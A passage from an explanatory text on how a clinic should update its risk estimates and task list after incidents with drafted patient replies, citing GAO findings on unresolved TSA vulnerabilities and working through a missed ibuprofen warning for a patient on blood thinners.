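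A single incident should affect the ranking only as much as it changes the estimates. The clinic already expects about ten missed emergencies a year to take effect, so one more is little reason to change that estimate, however upsetting the case. But suppose the team had estimated that a reply would disclose another patient's HIV result once in 50 years. If this happened in the first year, when the estimate gave it only a 2% chance, the team should suspect that its estimated rate was far too low.

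Changing the list is pointless if nobody fixes the problem. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine security vulnerabilities its covert tests had identified since 2015. GAO recommended deadlines, and the Department of Homeland Security added time frames for steps such as making one person responsible for each vulnerability. The clinic should likewise put one person in charge of each failure and set a date for the next test.

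Suppose the woman with the sore knee is admitted to hospital with bleeding, and her daughter complains. The clinic should first search for other patients on blood thinners who received the same advice, because some of them may still be taking ibuprofen. It can then revise its list of tasks. Task 4 already covers the missing ibuprofen warning, so the clinic doesn't need to add it. But the clinic learns from its log that the doctor never opened her record, and from an audit that his colleagues often leave records closed too, so it should move opening the record (task 2) up the list. It should also put each patient's medicines beside the draft, and then plant the same kind of error again to see whether the change worked.
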